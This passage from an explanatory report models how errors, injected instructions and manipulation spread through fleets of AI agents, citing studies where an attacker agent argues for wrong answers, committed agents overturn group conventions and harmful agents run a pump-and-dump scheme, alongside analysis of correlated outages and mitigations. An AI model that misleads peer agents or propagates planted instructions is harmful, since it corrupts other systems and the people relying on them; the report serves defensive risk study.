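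A power law with an exponent of about 2.1 and a cut-off at high degrees fitted the data best. Calin considers this inconclusive because the network is small and its degrees span less than a factor of 100. Using the observed degrees would be safer than extending the fitted curve to hubs larger than any observed.

Trust links show which agents could interact, but not how often they do, if ever. The data also omit other routes between agents, such as public web pages. It is unclear how the links formed. Agents that registered at about the same time often trusted each other, which Calin compares to friendships between people who live close together, but a script that linked new agents in batches would produce the same pattern. Predicting the shape of a larger network requires knowing which explanation is right.

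### Shared tools and shared hosting

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), the largest survey of agents' tools, covers 177,436 tools on 19,388 public Model Context Protocol servers. It found that their use was very uneven. Servers published by registered companies offered 5% of the tools but accounted for 58% of downloads. Tools for software and IT work made up 67% of the total, and servers that mainly offered such tools received 90% of downloads. A model in which every tool has the same number of users would miss this concentration.

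However, Stein had download figures for only 3,854 of the servers. The figures count installations, not how often agents call a tool, and they leave out servers that agents use remotely without installing anything. Organisations that install the same package also run separate copies, and a false claim can't pass between the copies unless both use the same account or data. A package's popularity is therefore evidence that many organisations depend on the same software, not that their agents are in contact.

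The survey is more useful for determining the direction of links. Stein distinguished tools that read information, tools that analyse it, and tools that change something outside the agent, such as a file or a web page. Tools of the last kind can write harmful content where others may read it, and their share of downloads rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026. That estimate assumes that an agent uses every tool on a server it installs.

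Remote tool servers could be shared resources, because agents from many organisations can call the same one. In *Characterizing Network Centralization and Observability in the Remote MCP Ecosystem*, Sohail (2026) tried to contact 179 of them and reached 76. Sohail used the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, a measure of market concentration, to measure how concentrated their hosting was. The index is the sum of the squares of each provider's share. It is 1 if one provider has everything and 0.25 if four providers have equal shares, and Sohail treats anything above 0.25 as highly concentrated.

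Cloudflare's network carried 65 of the 76 servers, or 85.5%. The square of that share is 0.731, and adding the squared shares of the five smaller providers brings the index to 0.736. If someone picked a server at random twice, there would be a 73.6% chance that both picks were on the same provider's network.

That figure depends heavily on where the servers came from. Sohail tried 150 servers from Smithery, a commercial registry, and 29 from the official registry. The 56 Smithery servers that responded were all on Smithery's own platform. If Cloudflare carried all 56, as their shared domain suggests, the index for the other 20 servers is about 0.28. The measurements date from June 2025, according to the study.

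Sharing a hosting company does not put agents in contact with each other. An outage at Cloudflare could cut off most of these servers at once, but a false claim doesn't spread from one server to another just because Cloudflare carries traffic for both. A researcher would have to look inside a server to find out whether agents share data through it, and 63 of the 76 servers required a login even to list their tools.

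| Study | What it counted | What that represents | Use in a model of spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calin | Trust links between agents | Possible links | Degrees, clustering and separate groups |
| Stein | Published tools and their installations | Common software | Uneven use, and which tools can write |
| Sohail | Networks that carry tool servers | Common hosting | Failures that strike together, but not contacts |

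### When a model can leave the network out

A mean-field equation would be convenient with so little data because it tracks only the infected share of all agents, but its accuracy depends on the network. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) tested when such equations can replace expensive simulations of language-model agents. In epidemic models, the equation was accurate when every node was linked to every other and less accurate when each node had the same limited number of contacts. It failed near the threshold on a network with strong hubs and on a real Facebook network.

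Itkin argues that the equation's accuracy depends mainly on what each agent reads. If all agents read the same message board, they respond to the same content and their individual differences average out. The equation's error is then inversely proportional to the square root of the number of agents, so quadrupling the agents halves the error. If each team reads its own board, everyone in a team is misled in the same way. Adding agents to existing teams doesn't remove the resulting error, but adding more teams does. An equation that tracks each team separately also fixes the problem.

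To test this on language models, Itkin fitted simple response curves to 13 sets of their answers and simulated populations that followed those curves. The predictions about shared boards, team boards and the remedy all held for 12 of the 13 sets. For the other set, from GPT-4o mini, tracking the groups separately helped less than predicted.

Where the network does matter, the feature that a modeller has to add can vary. In one simulated epidemic, an equation that grouped people by their number of contacts more than halved the error in predicted daily deaths. In another, the equation without a network overestimated the peak mainly because it ignored clustering, and hubs mattered less.

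Itkin tested the assumed network most directly on Smallville, a simulated town of 25 language-model agents that other researchers built in 2023. In the original simulation, news of a Valentine's Day party reached 13 agents. Itkin used DeepSeek's answers to estimate how likely an agent was to pass the news on, but did not have the town's original network of relationships and had to assume one.

| Assumed acquaintances per agent | Agents the news reached |
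|---|---|
| 4 | About 7 |
| 6 | 11.4 |
| 10 | About 19 |
| Everyone | 25 |

The range includes the original 13, but this is only weak evidence for the model because almost any result between 7 and 25 would match some assumed number of acquaintances. Itkin doesn't claim to have reproduced the exact figure.

A mean-field equation is therefore a reasonable way to estimate what share of a large fleet will be infected, if the reproduction number is well above one and all agents either read the same resource or meet partners at random. It can't give the probability that an outbreak takes off or the size of an unusually bad one, because it produces the same outcome every time.

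### Where small errors change the forecast most

Boudreau and colleagues measured how errors in the inputs affect a forecast. They started with the probabilities that an infected individual infects nobody, one other, two others and so on. They changed each probability by a small random amount, rescaled them to add up to one, and recalculated the chance that the outbreak dies out. They did this 1,000 times for each combination of reproduction number *R* and dispersion parameter *k*. Their sensitivity score is high if small changes in the probabilities produce large relative changes in that chance.

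The score was 0.52 to 0.54 for influenza in Italy in 2009 and 0.08 to 0.28 for the virus that causes COVID-19, which spread much less evenly. The lower score can mislead anyone interested in take-off. If the chance of extinction falls from 90% to 89%, it changes by only about 1%, but the probability of take-off rises by a tenth, from 10% to 11%.

The earlier branching-process formulas show which errors matter most for take-off. In this table, "even" spread follows a Poisson distribution and "uneven" spread follows a negative binomial distribution.

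| Spread | Assumed value | True value | Forecast take-off probability | True take-off probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | *R* = 1.1 | *R* = 1.2 | 18% | 31% |
| Even | *R* = 2.0 | *R* = 2.1 | 80% | 82% |
| Uneven, *R* = 1.1 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.2 | 1.7% | 3.1% |
| Uneven, *R* = 2.0 | *k* = 0.1 | *k* = 0.2 | 11% | 19% |

If agents spread an infection evenly and *R* is close to one, the best use of extra data is to estimate *R* more precisely. If a few agents or files cause most infections, it is also important to measure how uneven the spread is.

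The type of network also affects the transmission probabilities at which forecasts are most fragile. On purely random networks, Boudreau and colleagues found that sensitivity was greatest at the threshold, especially if agents had few contacts. On networks with a power-law exponent between about 2.2 and 3, sensitivity had a second, larger peak at higher transmission probabilities. For exponents above 3, it kept rising as transmission became more likely. Calin's estimate of 2.1 is just below the 2.2 to 3 range, so a small error in the exponent would change which transmission probabilities make forecasts most fragile.

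### From logs to a forecast

A defensible model starts with records of what agents read and wrote. Each entry should identify the agent's session, the resource, the time and the version of the content. The version connects each read to the write that produced the content. The model should represent agents and resources as separate nodes, with one-way links for reading and writing, so that all readers of a file depend on the same write.

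Logs record only the links that agents used, so the modeller should also run the model with all the links that permissions allow. The difference between the two forecasts shows how much the log-based one depends on agents continuing to behave as they did during the logging period.

The next step is to fit several network models to the first half of the log and compare them with the second half, using features that the fitting did not force them to match. One model can be the logged network itself. Another can rearrange its links at random while keeping the number of resources each agent uses and the number of users each resource has. A third can also preserve the division into teams, and a fully mixed model can serve as a baseline. For a network like the Pilot Protocol's, a purely random model would fail this test because it would put 99% of agents in the largest connected group instead of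 66%.

Several models may pass this check and still predict different outbreaks. The modeller should report their results separately, because an average would hide the disagreement. Each model should be run on many random networks, with many outbreaks on each, to separate variation between networks from variation between outbreaks on the same network. If the take-off probability is about 16%, estimating it with a standard error of one percentage point takes about 1,300 independent outbreaks. Studying very large outbreaks takes more runs, since only ten outbreaks out of 1,000 lie above the 99th percentile.

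For each model, the report should give the mean outbreak size, the take-off probability and several upper percentiles of outbreak size. It should also give where outbreaks start and define how many agents an outbreak must reach to count as large. A single percentile can be very misleading. In the earlier fleet of 1,000 agents with shared files and an *R* of 2, the 80th percentile is one agent and the 90th is about 800.

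The modeller should then repeat the calculation with the transmission, reading, writing and recovery rates at the ends of their plausible ranges. If technicians could handle the 99th percentile under every model and every set of rates, the choice of network doesn't affect that decision. If they could handle it under only some models, the most useful thing to measure next is whatever distinguishes those models from the others. In Smallville, that would be how many acquaintances each agent has.

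## Do errors and opinions spread as infections do?

Even with the right network, a forecast depends on how agents respond to what they read. The estimates of outbreak size so far mostly treat each infected neighbour as a separate chance of infection. That suits an instruction hidden in a file, which an agent either obeys or ignores, but it may not suit a false claim or an opinion. An agent may need to hear a claim from more than one colleague before accepting it, as in the earlier model with group contacts, or it may weigh how reliable the report looks, as the grok-4.3 agents did.

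### Three rules for the same four neighbours

Suppose an assistant has four neighbours, and some of them repeat a false claim. Under simple contagion, as in the contact process, each neighbour that repeats the claim has the same chance of convincing the assistant, whatever the others do.

Under threshold contagion, which Duncan Watts analysed on random networks in 2002, the assistant adopts the claim once a large enough share of its neighbours have adopted it. That share is its adoption threshold, which applies to a single agent, unlike the epidemic threshold, which applies to a whole network.

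In opinion averaging, each agent holds a belief with a strength between 0 and 1, rather than being simply infected or clean. It repeatedly moves that belief towards the average of its neighbours' beliefs. In Friedkin and Johnsen's 1990 version, agents can also be stubborn, meaning they always give some weight to their initial belief.

The table compares the three rules for an assistant that starts out disbelieving the claim. Under simple contagion, each neighbour that repeats the claim has a 50% chance of convincing the assistant. Under the threshold rule, the assistant's adoption threshold is half of its neighbours. Under averaging, it gives 70% of the weight to its neighbours' opinions, which stay fixed.

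| Neighbours repeating the claim | Simple contagion: chance of adoption | Threshold contagion | Averaging: final strength of belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | Rejects | 0.18 |
| Two | 75% | Adopts | 0.35 |
| Three | 88% | Adopts | 0.53 |
| Four | 94% | Adopts | 0.70 |

Suppose a large fleet of these assistants is arranged in a ring, with each one linked to the two nearest assistants on each side, and two adjacent assistants start with the claim. Under the threshold rule, the next assistant along adopts it because two of its four neighbours already have. The one after that then also has two adopters among its neighbours, and the claim spreads around the whole ring. If each assistant instead has four random links, the two starters almost certainly have no neighbour in common. No other assistant then has more than one adopter among its neighbours, so the claim doesn't spread.

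Simple contagion, by contrast, spreads further on the random network than on the ring. On the random network, a large outbreak reaches 85% of the assistants. On the ring, only three links cross the gap between one assistant and the next. There is a one-in-eight chance that all three fail to transmit, and the outbreak then can't pass that point. An outbreak that starts with one assistant therefore reaches an average of at most 17 assistants, however long the ring is.

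Extra contacts can also slow a threshold contagion without slowing a simple one. If the assistant gains four clean neighbours, the share of its neighbours that have adopted the claim falls from two in four to two in eight, below its threshold of one half. Under simple contagion, the extra neighbours don't protect it and may later become infected themselves. A hub with 44 contacts and the same threshold would need 22 of them to adopt the claim first. Hubs that catch a simple contagion early can therefore hold back a threshold contagion.

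### How easily language models follow others

In *The amplifier effect of artificial agents in social contagion*, Feng, Hitz and colleagues (2025) compared the adoption thresholds of language models with those of people. They used existing answers from 277 people who had chosen between energy policies and 284 who had chosen between messaging apps. Each option came with the percentage of the person's peers who already supported or used it. The researchers then asked five models to make the same kinds of choices while playing each person, based on details such as age, education and income.

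The models had lower adoption thresholds than people in both tests. In the policy test, peer support accounted for 13% of the total importance people gave to a policy's features. The figure was 51% for GPT-3.5 and between 24% and 32% for the Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini models. GPT-5 mini was an exception at 12%, although a given rise in peer support still affected its choices more than people's.

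An agent with four neighbours and an adoption threshold below one quarter adopts as soon as one neighbour does. Among such agents, a threshold contagion spreads like a simple contagion in which every contact succeeds, and it no longer requires neighbouring agents to have neighbours in common.

Feng and colleagues used the estimated thresholds to simulate adoption on 18 real networks. When 20% of the nodes were GPT-3.5 agents and a random 1% of nodes started as adopters, energy policies gained 1.14 times as much support as in a network of people alone, and messaging apps gained 2.22 times as many users.

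Those two figures come from the oldest of the five models, and no agents interacted in the choice tests. Following others also makes sense when choosing a messaging app, because the app is more useful if friends already have it. The results are therefore only weak evidence that an agent would accept a false claim because several other agents repeat it.

### One stubborn agent among six

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, directly tested how false claims spread among agents. Six agents discussed multiple-choice questions for ten rounds, and in each round every agent stated how likely it thought each answer was. One of the six was an attacker instructed to defend a randomly chosen wrong answer. The researchers ran the test with six language models on 200 questions, half about common sense and half about choosing software tools.

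Attack success is the share of benign agents' answers that changed from right to wrong, counting only questions that all the benign agents answered correctly when no attacker was present.

| Attacker's position | Agents it addresses directly | Other agents that each of these hears | Attack success | Attacker's weight in the averaging model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hub of a star | 5 | 0 | 65% | 70% |
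| Complete network | 5 | 4 | 33% | 32% |
| Leaf of a star | 1 | 4 | 24% | 18% |

The last column follows from the averaging rule if benign agents give 70% of the weight to their neighbours and listen to all of them equally. In the complete network, for example, set the attacker's belief to 1 and everyone else's initial belief to 0. One-fifth of what a benign agent hears comes from the attacker and four-fifths from other benign agents, so its final belief *b* satisfies

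*b* = 0.7(0.2 + 0.8*b*)

which gives *b* = 0.32. The value of 70% is only an illustration, and a weight in a belief is not the same thing as a share of wrong answers. The order of the positions is therefore a fairer comparison than the exact numbers.

Attack success was only half as high in the complete network as in the star with the attacker at the hub, probably because each benign agent in the complete network also heard from four others that had started with the right answer. Under simple contagion, where each link has a fixed chance of transmission, the complete network should be at least as vulnerable as the star. The attacker addresses the same five agents in both, but in the complete network each agent it misleads can also mislead others.

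The hub result also involves no contagion between benign agents, because those agents could receive messages only from the attacker. The leaf result is some evidence of contagion. The attacker could address only the benign hub, and misleading that one agent every time would have produced an attack success rate of only 20%. The measured rate was 24%, which suggests that the hub sometimes passed the wrong answer on.

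When Abedini and colleagues fitted the averaging model to the agents' stated beliefs, it explained between 85% and 98% of the variance, depending on the language model and the type of question. When they fitted it only to beliefs stated up to round seven, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variance in the last three rounds. This is good evidence that averaging describes short debates of this kind. But the format favoured the model, since the agents had to state their beliefs as numbers and revise them every round.

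In the averaging model, an agent that never changes its belief keeps influencing the others, so that belief can't die out early as an infection can. If the other agents give no lasting weight to their initial beliefs, every agent connected to the stubborn one eventually adopts its belief. If they do give lasting weight to their initial beliefs, and weight all their neighbours equally, the stubborn agent's influence in a complete network shrinks towards zero as the network grows. At the hub of a star network, however, it keeps its full 70% influence regardless of the number of leaves.

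### Overturning a settled convention

An attacker may want to change something that a group of agents already agrees on, such as a file format or the name of a project. Passaro, Flint and colleagues (2026), in *Network topology shapes consensus and vulnerability in LLM populations*, studied this with a naming game. In each interaction, two linked agents each choose one of two words and succeed if their choices match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions. The researchers could simulate up to 100,000 agents because, instead of calling a language model for each choice, they used probabilities that earlier work had extracted from GPT-4o, Llama 3.1 70B, QwQ-32B and Phi-4.

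To test an established convention, the researchers started with 10,000 agents that agreed on one of two words, then added committed agents that always chose the other. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that overturns the convention in at least half of the runs. This table gives the median critical mass across all models and word pairs.

| Network | Committed agents at the hubs | Placed at random | At the least connected nodes |
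|---|---|---|---|
| Strong hubs | 3% | 16% | 35% |
| Few large hubs | 6% | 13% | 15% |

Even an attacker who targeted the hubs would typically need about 260 of the 10,000 agents, whereas one infected agent can be enough to start an epidemic above the threshold. Conventions among Llama agents were sometimes much more fragile. In six of nine word pairs, between 1 and 32 committed agents overturned the word that Llama agents favoured less. In some other cases, the starting convention collapsed without any committed agents.

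Sparse links slowed agreement but often made an existing agreement easier to break. When each agent had four random neighbours, reaching agreement took up to 12 times as long as in a fully mixed population. But in the sparse network, a typical critical mass of 13% could overturn the favoured word when Phi-4 agents were placed randomly, compared with 29% in the mixed population. Llama showed the opposite pattern, with a critical mass of 31% in the sparse network and 24% in the mixed population. Modellers therefore can't assume that fewer links make a convention safer, or that they affect every language model in the same way.

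Agreement also depended on whether agents kept the same neighbours. Llama agents choosing between "young" and "old" always reached agreement when each had four fixed neighbours, but never did in fully mixed populations or when the researchers reshuffled each agent's four links before every interaction. An equation that assumes random partners would wrongly predict lasting disagreement in the fixed network.

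In this game, neither word is correct and there is no penalty for switching, so the results apply more directly to shared habits than to factual errors, which an agent can check against other evidence.

### Harmful minorities in growing populations

Measuring how the critical mass changes with population size can help distinguish the rules. Under simple contagion, the number of infected agents needed for an even chance of a large outbreak hardly depends on the size of the fleet. In the earlier fleet with shared files, a single infected agent started a large outbreak 16% of the time, so four separate infected agents would start at least one large outbreak about half the time, whether the fleet had a thousand agents or a million. If every agent instead adopted a behaviour once a fixed share of the whole population had done so, the number needed would grow in proportion to the population.

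*WolfSociety* (Zhang, Lu-Liang and colleagues, 2026) found something in between. It simulated agents that exchanged messages over a social network and traded in a shared market for 30 days. In the main scenario, harmful agents ran a pump-and-dump scheme, promoting an asset to raise its price and then selling it. A run counted as a collapse if harmful information spread widely and the market also suffered a severe price distortion or liquidity shortage.

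With 100 agents, half of the runs collapsed when 4.7% of the agents, or about 5, were harmful. With 2,000 agents, the same collapse rate took 2.2%, or about 44, so a fixed number of harmful agents did less damage in the larger population.

The researchers also changed how the agents interacted in the simulation. Letting messages reach more agents lowered the critical share, but making agents follow those messages more closely had little effect on it.

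The result is harder to interpret as contagion because every agent could see the same market prices, so a fall in price could affect many agents at once without any message passing between them. The percentages also depend on the cut-offs that Zhang and colleagues chose to define a collapse. Two of three other kinds of market manipulation also produced a sharp rise in collapses, but the third never caused a collapse as often as 50% of the time.

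### What an influence coefficient measures

Some researchers try to infer the risk of an outbreak from how strongly pairs of agents influence each other. Liu (2026), in *Contagion Networks*, tested three agents that judged one another's answers. Each agent had a weight for each of five ways of answering, such as working step by step or citing evidence. After a judge picked the better of two answers, the agent raised the weight of the winning approach by 8% and cut the weight of the losing one by 4%. Liu's influence coefficient is the overall change in an agent's weights after 20 rounds with one judge, relative to their original size.

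For three copies of DeepSeek-chat, the six coefficients ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. Liu put them in a matrix, with ones on the diagonal for each agent's influence on itself. The largest eigenvalue was 1.39, and Liu took a value above one to mean that preferences would cascade if all the agents judged one another.

But with ones on the diagonal, the eigenvalue exceeds one whenever all the agents influence each other positively, however weakly. If all six coefficients were 0.001, it would be 1.002. Liu acknowledges this and treats the excess over one as the meaningful quantity, but the experiment doesn't establish how large an excess would be dangerous. With zeros on the diagonal, the eigenvalue would be 0.39. In a next-generation matrix, that would mean an infection dies out, but the conclusion isn't valid here either, because these coefficients, unlike the entries of a next-generation matrix,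 aren't numbers of new infections.

The coefficient also measures how far an agent's weights moved but not the direction, so even a judge that flips a coin gets a positive score. In one comparison, coin-flipping judges averaged 0.169 and language models 0.149 (p = 0.59). In another, the language models scored higher, at 0.202 compared with 0.134, but that difference wasn't statistically significant either.

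The matrix for the coin-flipping judges had an eigenvalue of about 1.19, so they too would count as causing a cascade. Liu argues that the higher eigenvalues for language models show real influence. However, the six coin-flip coefficients average 0.169, which would give an eigenvalue of 1.34 if they were roughly equal. The reported 1.19 is possible only if they were very uneven, which would be further evidence that the measure is noisy with three agents. Liu also reports two repetitions for the DeepSeek matrix in some passages and four in others.

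Liu also concludes that the same agents suppress preferences in a chain but amplify them in a complete network, but Liu used different measures for the two networks. For the chain, Liu multiplied three coefficients, 0.254 × 0.113 × 0.191, to get 0.0055. The product of positive numbers below one is always smaller than each of them. For the complete network, the evidence included a fall of 0.9% to 1.6% in the diversity of each agent's approaches. A fair comparison would measure the same outcome in both networks.

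The same author later reconsidered claims of this kind in *The Contagion Tensor* (Liu, 2026). The audit lists an earlier result with an eigenvalue of 1.402 and a p-value of 0.59, figures that also appear in *Contagion Networks*. It concludes that connecting the agents did not measurably increase their influence on one another compared with keeping them isolated.

Liu also traced an apparent effect to a simulator's code. Simulated agents that exchanged images drifted 40% further from an even spread of answers than isolated agents that used text. But one module added noise and a shift to the image agents alone. When Liu switched it off and changed nothing else, the image agents drifted 13% less than the isolated text agents.

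In a later test with GPT-4o-mini, connected agents that received real images drifted 72% further than isolated agents that received text. Liu presents this as support for the simulated effect, but the two groups differed in both image input and contact with other agents. In the simulation, even isolated agents with images drifted about 50% further than the text baseline. The right comparison would be with isolated GPT-4o-mini agents that received images.

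An influence coefficient that clearly exceeds the coin-flip score is evidence that one agent can change another's behaviour under the conditions of the test. It doesn't give a reproduction number, because it doesn't show whether the changed agent affects others in turn. Suppose one agent makes a claim to ten others and shifts them by an average of 0.3, on a scale where 1 means full adoption. If three of them adopt the claim fully and repeat it while the other seven don't move, the reproduction number is 3. If all ten move by 0.3 and none repeats the claim, it is zero. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could introduce each of the ten to agents that have had no contact with the first one, and count how many of those agents adopt the claim.

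## When do many agents fail together without infecting one another?

An overload or a shared fault can stop hundreds of agents on the same day, even when the reproduction number is zero.

### One round of load-shifting

Suppose agents send 240 requests a second to four model providers, 60 to each. Provider A loses power, and its 60 requests move to the other three in equal shares.

| Provider | Capacity (requests per second) | Load at first | Load after A fails | Load after B fails |
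|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 60 | Offline | Offline |
| B | 75 | 60 | 80, too many | Offline |
| C | 90 | 60 | 80 | 120, too many |
| D | 110 | 60 | 80 | 120, too many |

B now receives 80 requests a second but can handle only 75, so it fails too. Its load moves to C and D, which also fail. Every request was legitimate, and no agent misled another.

After A failed, the other three providers could together handle 275 requests a second, more than the 240 that agents were sending. If the agents had divided their requests in proportion to capacity, B, C and D would have received about 65, 79 and 96, and all three would have kept working. But if the agents that lost A had sent every request twice because replies were slow, demand would have risen to 300, which exceeds the three providers' combined capacity however the requests are divided.

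Overload can have a sharp threshold. If four equal providers each run at 75% of capacity and one fails, the other three have just enough capacity to take on its load. At 76%, splitting that load equally overloads all three.

### Seven agents competing for capacity

Agents may also have to decide on their own when to use a limited resource. *Three AI-agents walk into a bar* (2026) traces this problem to the El Farol bar, a thought experiment in which people decide separately whether to visit a bar with limited space. Earlier work found that simple agents can keep attendance near capacity if their strategies are varied and unrelated.

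Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, tested seven agents sharing a resource that could serve between one and six of them at a time. The agents ran on small versions of the language models GPT-2, Pythia and OPT. In each round, they saw how many agents had recently tried to use the resource, and their models predicted the next number. A program then set each agent's probability of trying, based on the prediction and on whether the agent tended to follow its model or do the opposite. Agents gained a point for using the resource when there was room or holding back when there wasn't, and otherwise lost a point.

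Johnson compared agents that used the same model with agents that used different models, and switched on learning and group formation. His baseline was independent coin flips, weighted so that average demand equalled capacity.

When capacity was scarce, coin flips caused the least overload. With room for only one agent, the population that combined different models, learning and groups overloaded the resource in 91.5% of rounds, compared with about 26% expected from coin flips. The order reversed once there was room for more than about half of the agents. With plenty of capacity, different models that learned caused almost no overload, while coin flips would still overload a resource with room for five agents in about 36% of rounds.

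Johnson attributes the reversal to agents acting alike. When they could sense one another's groups, they usually settled into two opposing groups of three and one agent on its own. Three agents arriving together fit into a resource with room for four but overload one with room for two. Even so, groups were better than all seven acting together. In a version with 15 agents, adding groups reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points when there was room for 40% of the agents, but increased it by 8.9 points when there was room for 67%.

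The study is only weak evidence that using different models causes overload. The coin flips had an advantage because Johnson set them to the right average demand. Under scarcity, the population of identical models that learned did worst, so different models did better when both populations could learn. The models were also tiny by current standards, although Johnson argues that they suit devices that must work without a reliable internet connection. He also reports that GPT-4-turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did worse than smaller models in the same kind of game.

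### A small chance of a shared fault

Agents can fail from a common cause without competing for anything. Suppose a company runs 1,000 agents, and each has a 5% chance of failing on any day, independently of the others. The number of daily failures then has a mean of 50 and a variance of 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 47.5.

Now suppose that all the agents also depend on one model, which has a one in 1,000 chance each day of a fault that stops every agent. The mean barely changes:

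0.999 × 50 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 50.95

The variance has two parts, like the earlier variance within and between networks. Variation among ordinary days contributes 0.999 × 47.5, or about 47. The difference between the means for ordinary days and fault days, 50 and 1,000, contributes 0.001 × 0.999 × 950², or about 902. The total is about 949, or 20 times the original variance, although the mean has risen by only 2%.

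With *N* agents, a failure probability *p* and a shared-fault probability *s*, the general formula is

variance = (1 − *s*)*Np*(1 − *p*) + *s*(1 − *s*)*N*²(1 − *p*)²

The first term grows in proportion to *N* and the second in proportion to *N*², so the shared fault dominates in large fleets.

| Number of agents | Standard deviation without the shared fault, as a share of the fleet | With the shared fault |
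|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.2% | 3.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.7% | 3.1% |
| 10,000 | 0.2% | 3.0% |

Adding agents makes the failure rate more predictable only if they fail independently. With the shared fault, the standard deviation of the number of failures never falls below about 3% of the fleet, however many agents are added.

The company could easily overlook this risk. The fault has a 69% chance of not occurring in a year, and the records for that year would then look the same as those of independent agents. The correlation between any two agents' failures is also low, at about 0.02.

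### How independent are different models?

Using models from several suppliers doesn't guarantee that agents will make different mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a classic experiment in which Knight and Leveson found that independently written programs failed on the same inputs far more often than chance would predict. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus later repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by coding agents using 23 models, and again found substantial common failures.

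Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, measured how often small open models made mistakes on the same two-choice questions. The models answered separately, so none could influence another. The correlation between errors was 0.68 for copies of the same model and 0.40 for different models. If *ρ* is the correlation, *N* agents provide as much information as

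*N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. Ten copies of one model therefore count as about 1.4 independent forecasters, and ten agents with the cross-model correlation count as about 2.2. However many agents are added, these numbers can't exceed about 1.5 and 2.5. The questions concerned common misconceptions, which may have inflated the correlations because models can learn the same misconception from similar training data.

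Larger models also make similar errors, but some measurements make this similarity seem more informative than it is. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. An error here is the difference between a forecast and what happened, so even ideal forecasters would have correlated errors. If two of them give a fair coin a 50% chance of heads, they are wrong by the same amount in the same direction on every flip.

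In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models 64 trading scenarios. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between an asset's price and its true value, which is one good reason for models to trade alike. The remainders were still correlated across models, so averaging any number of models could not reduce the variance of the remainder below 0.010, about half of the 0.021 for a single model. More capable pairs of models were more correlated, but sharing a provider made no significant difference. Seven models make only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the evidence is weaker than 21 independent comparisons would give.

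Agents can also fail together because they read the same faulty information. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues gave every agent the same eight comments, all claiming that the displayed fair value was 25% to 30% too high. When all the traders were language models, the market's pricing error rose to five to seven times its baseline. With neutral comments, replacing random traders with language models made prices more accurate. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) argues that a faulty data source or tool can similarly mislead all the agents voting on a decision, even if each runs on a different model.

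### Why insurers worry about a few providers

Insurance relies on most customers not claiming at the same time. If the 1,000 agents in the earlier example were insured companies, the shared fault would raise the average number of claims by only 2%, but the insurer would need enough money to pay all 1,000 at once.

*The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions. It identified dependence on a few model providers as the clearest new problem for insurers, because one provider's failure could cause losses at many insured companies at once. None of the products publicly offered cover for those combined losses. The paper quotes Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who warned that insurers could absorb a very large loss at one customer but would struggle to price "a systemic, correlated, aggregated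 risk".

Hurricanes also cause many claims at once, but insurers can use a storm's measured strength to decide when a catastrophe bond pays out. Leung and colleagues point out that AI failures have no accepted equivalent measure. A subtle error in a model that stays online might cost customers far more than a long outage. Leung and colleagues expect providers' own guarantees and customers' use of backup providers to come first, and a government backstop last.

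Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. They advise insurers to exclude losses from these providers' failures for now. Kalinich is one of their co-authors, so the two reports are not fully independent evidence of what insurers think. Leung and colleagues also relied on public descriptions of policies rather than the contracts, and no AI provider's failure has yet tested the market in this way.

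### Joint losses without a shared model

Nagaraj and Lee show that agents can suffer extreme losses together even if they share no model, prompt or tool. In their model, each agent has its own random source of harm, averaging 0.15 units. Each agent also adds a fraction λ of the other agents' average harm, because it copies or responds to what they do. In a large fleet, this raises the average harm to 0.15/(1 − λ), which is 0.167 if λ is 0.1 and 0.375 if λ is 0.6.

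A constant λ raises the average harm in a large fleet but does not make that average riskier, because the agents' own random harms still cancel out. The risk does rise if agents rely on one another more under stress. Suppose λ is normally 0.1 but rises to 0.6 for everyone in the 3% of periods that are stressful. The mean harm is then 0.173. The worst 5% of periods include all the stressful ones, where harm averages 0.375, and some normal ones, where it averages 0.167, for an overall mean of 0.292. Using a different model for every agent would not remove this extra risk.

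The agents can fail together because the same stressful periods affect them all. Nagaraj and Lee found that splitting the fleet into groups that respond only to their own members reduces the risk if each group experiences stress independently. But the reduction is slow, and a market-wide crisis would affect every group at once.

They call the central assumption, that agents defer more under stress, a conjecture. They cite an experiment by Hansen and Lee in which language models followed their own information 61% to 97% of the time, compared with 46% to 51% for financial professionals. This suggests that λ may be low in ordinary conditions, but the experiment did not test whether λ rises under stress.

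### Why the cause determines the remedy

Cutting the links between agents can stop contagion, but it can't stop a fault that each agent gets directly from its model. It also doesn't relieve an overloaded provider, unless the agents were creating work for one another.

Using different models helps only with faults that those models don't share. In the earlier example, the company could divide its 1,000 agents equally among four providers, each with an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of a fault each day. The average number of failures would stay the same, but the shared faults would add about 225 to the variance instead of 902. Shared failures would usually be smaller but more common, with a 0.4% chance each day that at least one provider failed. Splitting the agents would not help if all four models relied on the same faulty tool, or if all four providers used a hosting company that went offline.

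In Johnson's study, different models caused more overload under scarcity than the coin flips did. Dividing agents among providers can also create the load-shifting problem. When one provider fails, its 250 agents may move to the other three, so the company also needs to know whether those providers have room for them.

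## What limits an outbreak, and at what cost?

An organisation can limit contagion by lowering the reproduction number or by restricting how many agents an outbreak can reach. Each kind of measure changes a different quantity in the spread models and has a typical way of failing.

| Quantity | Example of a measure | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Give each agent access only to the folders it needs | Agents that send just as many messages to fewer colleagues |
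| Adoption | Filter incoming content, or add a warning to agents' instructions | Content that the filter or warning doesn't cover |
| Agents' recovery | Restart infected agents with a clean memory | An infected file that the agent reads again |
| Resource cleaning | Delete or restore contaminated files | An infected agent that writes the content back |
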